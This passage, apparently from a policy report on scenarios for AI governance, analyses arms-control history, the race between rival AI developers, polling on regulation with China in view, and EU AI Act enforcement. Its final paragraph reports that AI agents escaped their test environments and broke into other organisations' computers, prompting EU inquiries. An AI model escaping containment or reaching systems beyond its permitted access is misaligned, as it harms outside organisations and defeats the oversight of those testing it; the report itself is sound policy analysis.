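B should sign only if *q* is above one-third. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of ratifying the deal and, once it has, an 80 percent chance of enforcing it. Then *q* is 0.64 and B expects to gain 4.6. If A's regulator is weaker and the chance of enforcement is only 40 percent, *q* falls to 0.32 and B expects to lose 0.2. B will refuse, even though A's legislature is just as likely to ratify as before.

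A weak regulator can also make an agreement easier to sign, since companies have little reason to fight rules that nobody will enforce. The number of signatures may then rise as regulatory capacity falls, but signatures alone do not amount to high coordination.

### Ratification in China

The standing committee of China's legislature approves important treaties, but its votes are not contested. A Chinese leader who wants an AI agreement is therefore unlikely to have it rejected the way the US Senate rejected Clinton's nuclear test ban treaty.

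Putnam's theory still applies, because ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. In China, the groups whose consent matters would include party leaders, security officials, ministries and provincial governments. Outsiders know little about how they bargain, so China's win-set is hard to estimate. The top leader, like any chief negotiator, can also veto an agreement that everyone else would accept.

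Leaders who face less domestic pressure have larger win-sets, meaning that more agreements would be acceptable at home, but this gives them less excuse to refuse concessions. Putnam observes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that domestic politics prevents a concession. American negotiators can point to the Senate and may get better terms as a result, but the Senate also gives their Chinese counterparts more reason to worry about whether Washington will deliver.

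For China, the risk of involuntary defection is probably greater after an agreement is approved. Local officials have often protected companies that bring growth and prestige. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors. An AI agreement could have the same problem if a province wanted to shield a successful developer. China's capacity to enforce the agreement at home would then affect the agreement's survival more than China's decision to sign.

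### When capacity and coordination rise together

Putnam's theory suggests that domestic capacity and international coordination are positively correlated in most cases. Capable regulators make a country's promises more believable, and companies that already follow rules have reason to want foreign competitors to follow them too. International pressure can also help officials pass domestic rules they already wanted, as at Bonn.

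The correlation between domestic regulation and international coordination can reverse when countries' rules are far apart. Suppose A, which could ratify any standard from 2 to 5, passes a law at 4 and hires staff to enforce it. Its ceiling rises to 6 as its companies get used to the rules, but its floor rises to 4 because its legislators will no longer accept a common standard that would weaken the law. The range of possible deals with B, which can still ratify 4 to 8, doubles from 4–5 to 4–6. But A can no longer reach a deal with a third country, C, which can ratify only 1 to 3. Before the law, the two could have agreed on anything from 2 to 3.

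An agreement that sets only a minimum would avoid this problem, because A could sign at 3 and keep its stricter law. The correlation might still turn negative if voters felt their own law protected them well enough. They would then lose less from no deal, and the win-set would shrink.

The theory does not determine how strong the correlation is. In the previous section's simple model, the correlation must reach 0.93 to keep mixed futures below 5 percent. That seems too high for countries where a single election can make a deal impossible to ratify while the regulator keeps all its staff.

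## Arms control between hostile powers

The composite axis puts intense rivalry and weak coordination at the same end. The Cold War is the obvious test of that pairing, because the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades preparing to destroy each other and still agreed to limit some of their weapons. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* uses a 1961 definition of arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for. She counts about 225 formal agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

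### A test ban ten months after Cuba

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following August they joined Britain in signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis had frightened the leaders, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. The treaty leaves out underground tests because instruments at the time could not always tell them from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

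The US Senate approved the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19. President Kennedy had won over his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, which helped to enlarge the American win-set (the range of agreements that could be ratified at home). The treaty, which is still in force, greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Each superpower later carried out more tests underground than it had conducted in total before 1963.

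### Moscow in May 1972

On 8 May 1972 President Nixon ordered the US Navy to mine the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later, and their governments signed three agreements within days.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for shooting down long-range missiles, later reduced to one. Both countries feared that effective defences would push the other to build more missiles. A companion agreement from the same talks, known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each side used its own satellites to check compliance with both agreements and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Incidents at Sea agreement required naval captains to keep clear of the other side's ships and not to simulate attacks on them.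 Captains could see for themselves whether the other side complied, and the two navies met regularly to review complaints.

The results were mixed. The superpowers fitted more warheads to each missile, which SALT I allowed. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty. The United States left that treaty in 2002, when its relations with Moscow were much friendlier than when the two signed it in 1972. The Incidents at Sea agreement outlasted the Soviet Union.

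The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to arms control while they continued to compete. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that Nixon's team pursued several at once in the ABM talks. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. On either account, signing an arms control agreement is poor evidence that rivalry has declined.

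### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the Moscow summit. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969.

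The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention still has no inspection system, partly because American officials worried that inspectors would expose US biodefence work. It is a much weaker example of coordination than its list of signatories suggests.

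### The transparency–security trade-off

American officials wanted proof of Soviet compliance but did not want foreign inspectors in their own laboratories. Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that a state can in principle always prove it is not arming by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but that states refuse because inspectors would also learn other things, such as where to aim an attack.

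In their model, country A monitors country B, which might arm in secret. An agreement has to be transparent enough for A to catch cheating. It also has to be secure enough for B, meaning that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter secret cheating if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

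The right-hand side is B's incentive to arm, where *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. *S*, on the left, is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or war, and A can offer B up to that amount as a reward for compliance. B loses the reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become obvious, or if it fails and A detects the attempt, which happens with probability *τ*.

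Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. A then has to detect at least 37.5 percent of failed attempts. If its satellites detect 40 percent, the two countries can sign without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If the satellites detect only 20 percent, they need an open deal, in which B admits inspectors. But if any inspection that raised detection above 30 percent would also show A how to cripple B's forces, no level of inspection satisfies both countries, and they keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

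Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however strongly B is tempted to cheat. B would lose nothing by accepting more inspections, so the two could raise *τ* until B no longer gained by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because the factories that made civilian planes could also make bombers. Inspectors could have told which they were making, but the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would also discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once satellites made it possible to count launchers.

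The third case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how important the cases are, not how much spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also claim that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off stops rivals from accepting enough monitoring to satisfy each other's hawks. This claim fits the doubts about detection that helped defeat the comprehensive test ban in the US Senate, but not the role of party politics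 in that vote.

### A missile treaty after the tension of 1983

In 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles that November. Four years later Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both countries eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

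The missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not keep track of them. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the two sides solved this by collecting less information. Inspectors watched the gates of one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so American engineers designed a scanner that could tell the two apart without opening the container. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding disorganisation.

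The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had many missiles of the kind the treaty banned, had never been a party. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and within weeks tested a missile with a range the treaty had prohibited. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

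### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. President Biden extended it for five years in 2021 without conditions. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons the treaty did not cover.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, but both sides said they still observed the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Some coordination therefore survived a very hostile period, though without inspectors neither side could directly check the other's warhead count.

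New START, the last treaty with binding limits on US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part. The limits lapsed while contact between Washington and Moscow was improving. On the day the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that they had suspended in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). China was a large part of the problem because its arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

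Replacement talks were slow to follow. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had refused to discuss Moscow's offer (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Even if the report is accurate, agreeing on that principle does not cap any country's arsenal.

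### Why the relation is not a straight line

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail, because countries hostile enough to need it are too hostile to achieve it. This is close to the assumption behind the composite axis. Gray was right that hostility makes agreements harder to reach, but it also gives countries more reason to want them. Friendly countries have little reason to limit each other's weapons. Britain and France, for example, do not negotiate over the size of each other's nuclear forces.

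Rivalry can affect both sides of Coe and Vaynman's inequality. In the example above, suppose that a sharper rivalry raises B's gain from arming from 30 to 40. A then has to detect 62.5 percent of failed attempts instead of 37.5 percent, which makes a deal harder. But a sharper rivalry can also make the arms race more expensive or more dangerous. If this raises the saving from a deal from 10 to 16 while B's gain rises to 40, the required detection falls to about 30 percent. However, a bitter enemy can probably make more use of what inspectors learn, so the amount of inspection B can safely allow may fall too.

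Vaynman's book adds what each side believes about the other. She argues that formal agreements are most likely when states are unsure whether a rival would cheat, often because a new leader or unrest has unsettled its politics. An enemy that seemed 90 percent certain to cheat may then seem only 60 percent certain, and a deal with strong monitoring becomes worth the risk. In 1987, she suggests, doubts on both sides probably helped the INF Treaty. In terms of demand and supply, her argument looks like this:

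| View of the other side | Demand for a formal deal | Ability to supply one | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will almost certainly cooperate | Low | High | Informal restraint without monitoring |
| Friendly so far, now uncertain | Rising | High | A formal deal with light monitoring, such as self-reporting |
| Hostile so far, now uncertain | High | Depends on inspections | A formal deal with intrusive monitoring |
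| Will almost certainly cheat | High | Low | No deal |

A correlation can miss a pattern like this altogether. Suppose friends and certain enemies each have a 10 percent chance of signing an agreement, and uncertain rivals have a 40 percent chance. If the three groups are the same size, the correlation between hostility and signing is zero, even though hostility makes a large difference. Counting agreements also understates coordination between friends, who often restrain themselves without writing anything down.

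Scenario writers should distinguish rivalry from tension. The superpowers were rivals throughout the Cold War, but they signed most of their arms control agreements when tension had eased, after a crisis had passed or a new leader had arrived. Talks tended to stop when tension was acute. A scenario with intense rivalry and a working agreement is therefore plausible, but one in which rivals sign the agreement during a military confrontation needs more explanation.

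### How far the cases can be trusted

These few cases mostly involve the same two countries, and they are famous because the negotiators succeeded. Vaynman's count of 225 agreements likewise leaves out the talks that failed. It also includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, which are weak evidence about bargaining between equals.

States also tend to give up what they value least. The test ban still allowed underground testing, SALT I did not limit warheads, and the United States had already abandoned biological weapons when it signed the convention banning them. The Soviet Union still valued its biological weapons and violated the convention. The INF Treaty is better evidence that hostile powers will give up weapons they value, because both countries had recently spent heavily on the missiles they destroyed, though these were a small part of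 their arsenals.

Nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without arms control. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) writes that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear race from getting worse. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank that draws on Gray, replies that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports this criticism, although the Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle it.

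### What carries over to AI

Coe and Vaynman say inspections are harder when a weapon is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, so they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. AI has features of both. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain and fill large buildings, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research describing computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But a trained model is a file that someone can copy, and the same data centre can serve office workers and an army.

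The failed talks on aircraft are probably a closer precedent for AI than the nuclear treaties. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell civilian from military ones, but they would have lost the civilian benefits. A limit on computing power for every large training run has the same advantage and drawback. It would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power.

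Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war would be catastrophic. He assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would be equally worried, and points to a public statement signed by leading AI figures in the United States and China. But that statement shows what prominent researchers and executives believe, not what political leaders believe, and the leaders who signed the test ban had lived through the Cuban crisis themselves. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise separates the question of why adversaries negotiate at all from the technical problem of verification.

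Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose devices inside AI chips that would prove how the chips were used. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs did not match. Like the scanner at the Soviet missile factory, such a device could in principle confirm compliance without revealing much else. Aarne and Petrie also suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for tampering. This would have a 63 percent chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices were compromised, but only a 0.1 percent chance if one was, and they note that one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

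NIPP's criticism of arms control would also apply to AI agreements, because detecting a violation is useful only if someone acts on it in time. The INF Treaty's parties argued for years over one cruise missile, but a developer that broke a limit on training could finish its model in months.

Private ownership makes the trade-off milder in one way, because civilian sites hold fewer military secrets and Coe and Vaynman therefore expect inspections there to be safer. But it may make the trade-off worse for AI, where the company's own secrets may be what a rival most wants. An inspector with enough access to a data centre might be able to copy the model, whereas a Soviet inspector could learn the dimensions of an American missile but could not take the missile. Governments also owned or controlled the missiles they agreed to destroy, but inspecting a private data centre or limiting training would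 probably require a domestic law.

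## Whether great-power rivalry weakens domestic AI rules

Safety rules can slow companies down, so a government that believes it is in a race may reject or relax them, and its rival may then do the same. If this effect is strong and reliable, intense rivalry and weak domestic regulation belong at the same end of a scenario axis. But rivalry can also lead governments to impose controls, and the two effects may apply to different rules.

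### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

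A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team does not care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than letting a rival win. However, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when:

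*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with a higher *µ*, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the risk of disaster when *µ* is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What teams know about capabilities | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
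|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous in every column when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

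Doubling enmity also raises the risk in every row, which supports putting rivalry and weak safety on one axis. But the model does not include governments, so applying it to domestic law requires treating each country as a single team and its laws as its safety level. If the teams are companies instead, rivalry can be a reason for a state to take control. A government that merged four of its developers would reduce a race of five teams to two, which at full enmity, with no information, would cut the risk from 80 to 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

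Another assumption in the model is that every precaution slows a team down. This is doubtful for security, since a developer that protects its AI model from theft also protects its lead.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In the model above, the bitterest rivals think losing is as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows a disaster to be much worse than losing. Two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, the catastrophe costs *C*, and the loser of a safe race gives up a share *W* of what the winner gets. If the other state is pausing, a state should pause too when:

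*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

Here *P* is its chance of winning if both pause, *s* is the safety level of a racing state (0.85) and *B* measures how much speed it gains by racing. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and *B* is 1.5, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below that threshold, and each pauses whatever the other does if the harm is above about 8.9. Between those values, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause.

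Milder rivalry also makes restraint easier in this model. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. But even if their rivalry stays the same, the states can switch from racing to pausing if they come to expect a greater loss from a catastrophe. When one state is far ahead, the two may make different choices. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would pause, while the laggard would race to catch up.

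The model assumes that the two states play only one round and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. It also leaves out the option of developing AI under stricter rules, which is what most domestic regulation involves. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 executive order as evidence that governments are becoming more worried, but Trump's decision to revoke it suggests the opposite.

### How American officials use the race argument

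Vice President JD Vance spoke against heavy regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In the first half of the speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he gave mainly economic reasons. He said that restrictions would favour established companies and burden small ones, and that they could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

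Vance wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, but he mentioned foreign adversaries mostly to justify protecting American technology. According to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and promised to block them. He did not name China, as TAG24's *JD Vance takes aim at European regulation and Beijing* points out.

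Five months later, the Trump administration linked deregulation to rivalry. In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called global technological dominance a national security imperative. The technology news site DIGIT reported that at the launch he described the competition with China as "a fight that will define the 21st century". The plan's main text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says companies must be free of red tape for America to keep its lead. It tells agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under Biden. But it also calls for tighter export controls and government tests of frontier models.

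In Congress, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI rules said the contest with China required rapid development, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*. Thierer, a policy analyst, told a House committee that European and state rules would undercut American efforts to stay ahead. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

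People kept making the argument after that defeat. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, lists Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks among those who have used it. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes how the argument came into conflict in June and July 2026 with the view that AI is dangerous enough to require a slowdown and global cooperation. It adds that many leading figures in the debate want to believe both.

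### Other explanations for deregulation

These statements are better evidence of which arguments officials expected to persuade people than of why officials acted. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the researcher Samm Sacks on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, officials would mention China whether or not it had influenced them.

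Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) attributes the push against state rules to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". The evidence for ideology is fairly strong. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The Action Plan cites a general order to deregulate across the federal government. It also tells a standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, a change with no obvious connection to China.

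The timing is also evidence against rivalry as the cause. Biden restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and required safety reports from American developers in 2023, so he treated China as a serious rival while adding rules at home. Policy then changed when a new president took office. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order six months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model in January 2025, though that release may have strengthened the case for deregulation. China has also issued binding AI rules during the rivalry.

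Lobbying is harder to separate from rivalry. Good Morning America (2025) reported that consumer advocates warned the Action Plan effectively let technology companies write their own rules. The AI Now Institute finds the race argument in antitrust and data privacy debates too, where large companies have commercial reasons to resist regulation. But companies would have little reason to use the argument if no official feared falling behind. Rivalry probably helped people who already wanted fewer rules win support, though the Senate vote suggests it could not do so reliably.

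### Polls and experiments on the race with China

If voters become less willing to regulate AI when they think about China, politicians have more room to relax the rules. No published experiment appears to have tested this effect on voters directly, by randomly showing some people a message about the AI race with China and then asking everyone about AI regulation. An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested messages about an arms race, but it measured views on military investment in AI.

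Two experiments on related subjects suggest that rivalry can affect support for domestic rules. *International Economic Relations and American Support for Antitrust Policy* found that Americans particularly disliked putting their own companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones. When the government used antitrust law against foreign companies, however, support for strong antitrust laws rose among strongly nationalistic people and fell among less nationalistic people. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* found that reminding Chinese internet users of the technology conflict made them more willing to share data with private companies, which does not necessarily mean they opposed privacy laws. *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* is apparently the registered plan for that experiment, with a target of 2,400 participants.

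Swartz, Gallup, Public First, America's New Majority Project and the AI Policy Institute (2025) have published results from ordinary polls that asked Americans about the choice more directly.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as quickly as possible | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed |
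| Swartz, 2,702 registered voters | Regulate more strictly even if China may take the lead | A majority for stricter regulation |
| Public First, Americans | Stay at the frontier, or develop responsibly even if countries like China lead | 43% frontier, 35% responsible |
| America's New Majority Project, same people asked twice | Develop AI as quickly as possible or set limits, before and after considering the threat of Chinese leadership | Speed rose from 19% to 33%, but 50% still wanted limits |
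| AI Policy Institute, Americans | Require cybersecurity, with adversaries like China as the reason, or avoid the burden on innovation | 64% for the requirements, 15% against |

The rise of 14 percentage points is the closest available estimate of the effect, but it is weak evidence because there was no comparison group, and people who hear the same question again after a warning may guess that the pollster expects a different answer. The gap between Gallup and Public First doesn't measure the effect of mentioning China either, because the questions differed in other ways. A proper experiment would be affordable, and would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a change of five points.

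Americans who care about leading in AI may still want rules. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, 22 percent said American leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports stronger support for leadership among people more familiar with AI. But Jones (2026) reports a poll in which guardrails were more popular than beating China. A coalition of artists that campaigns for AI rules sponsored the poll.

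In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Comparing so few countries cannot isolate the effect of rivalry, but the result suggests that rivalry does not strongly turn the public against regulation.

### Rivalry as a source of controls

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on producing and owning the materials used in nuclear weapons. It created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to manage them, and made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default. Earlier drafts had been more open, but Congress tightened the bill after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. Some law was needed to replace the army's wartime control, so rivalry was not the only cause. The Act also stopped most nuclear cooperation with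 Britain, America's partner in building the bomb, so very strict domestic rules came with weaker coordination even between allies.

The Act was much stricter about secrecy than about public safety. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear technology, and it assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that the fallout was not dangerous. A 1954 law let private companies run reactors under licence. Twenty years later, Congress moved safety regulation to a separate agency.

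Export controls on AI chips follow a similar logic. They require American companies to get a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China. The Action Plan proposes extending them to more parts used in chipmaking machines and using location checks to find smuggled chips. But the government can loosen these controls for commercial reasons while the rivalry continues. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

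The public tends to support technology controls. In a poll of 1,040 voters reported by TIME, 63 percent would make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, and 14 percent disagreed. Many supporters of such controls also want economic cooperation with China. American Compass defines "China hawks" as people who see China as a rival or adversary and oppose Chinese investment or chip exports to China. This group preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation by 55 to 24 percent.

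Rivalry can also lead to rules for developers. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their safety tests and their protections against model theft. Trump's Action Plan keeps government testing for cyber and weapons risks but describes it as a partnership with developers, which suggests that they could refuse. The plan is stricter about biology. It would require research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement instead of voluntary promises.

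Export controls on China might even make domestic safety rules easier to adopt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that a larger American lead would give Washington room to regulate at home. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. But export controls may increase both the lead and enmity. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* makes a different case for regulation, arguing that the United States will lose the race if people do not trust its AI enough to use it.

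### Which rules rivalry weakens

Rivalry probably changes the kind of regulation more than the amount, though the evidence for each kind is limited and mostly from the United States.

| Kind of rule | Likely effect of sharper rivalry | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection, competition and privacy | Weaker | The review of Federal Trade Commission cases and the data-sharing experiment in China |
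| Secrecy and export controls | Stronger, unless commercial interests prevail | The 1946 Act and the chip controls |
| Protection of AI models from theft | Stronger | Biden's reporting rules and the poll on cybersecurity requirements |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Could go either way | Mandatory reports under Biden, partnership with developers under Trump |

A single score for domestic regulatory capacity would hide this pattern. A government in an intense rivalry might be able to trace every advanced chip its companies sell, yet have no power to stop one of those companies from releasing an unsafe model. Some of the capacity built for security could carry over to safety, because inspectors who know how to check a data centre for spies could probably learn to check it for unsafe training.

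## Strong national rules without international coordination

Countries can regulate AI without a treaty. As of December 2026, the European Union, China, South Korea and some American states have binding AI laws. Governments have signed agreements on AI and set up expert networks, but each regulator still writes and enforces its own rules. The mixed future with high domestic capacity and low coordination therefore already exists in part, though the extent depends on enforcement.

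### The European Union

The EU has 27 member states, but it can be treated as a single country here because it has one AI law and one regulator for the largest models. Its AI Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and sets duties for general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots. An amending law in July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027, and postponed those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028.

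The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

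The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

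In those incidents, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The AI Office questioned both companies in October. By mid-October it had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

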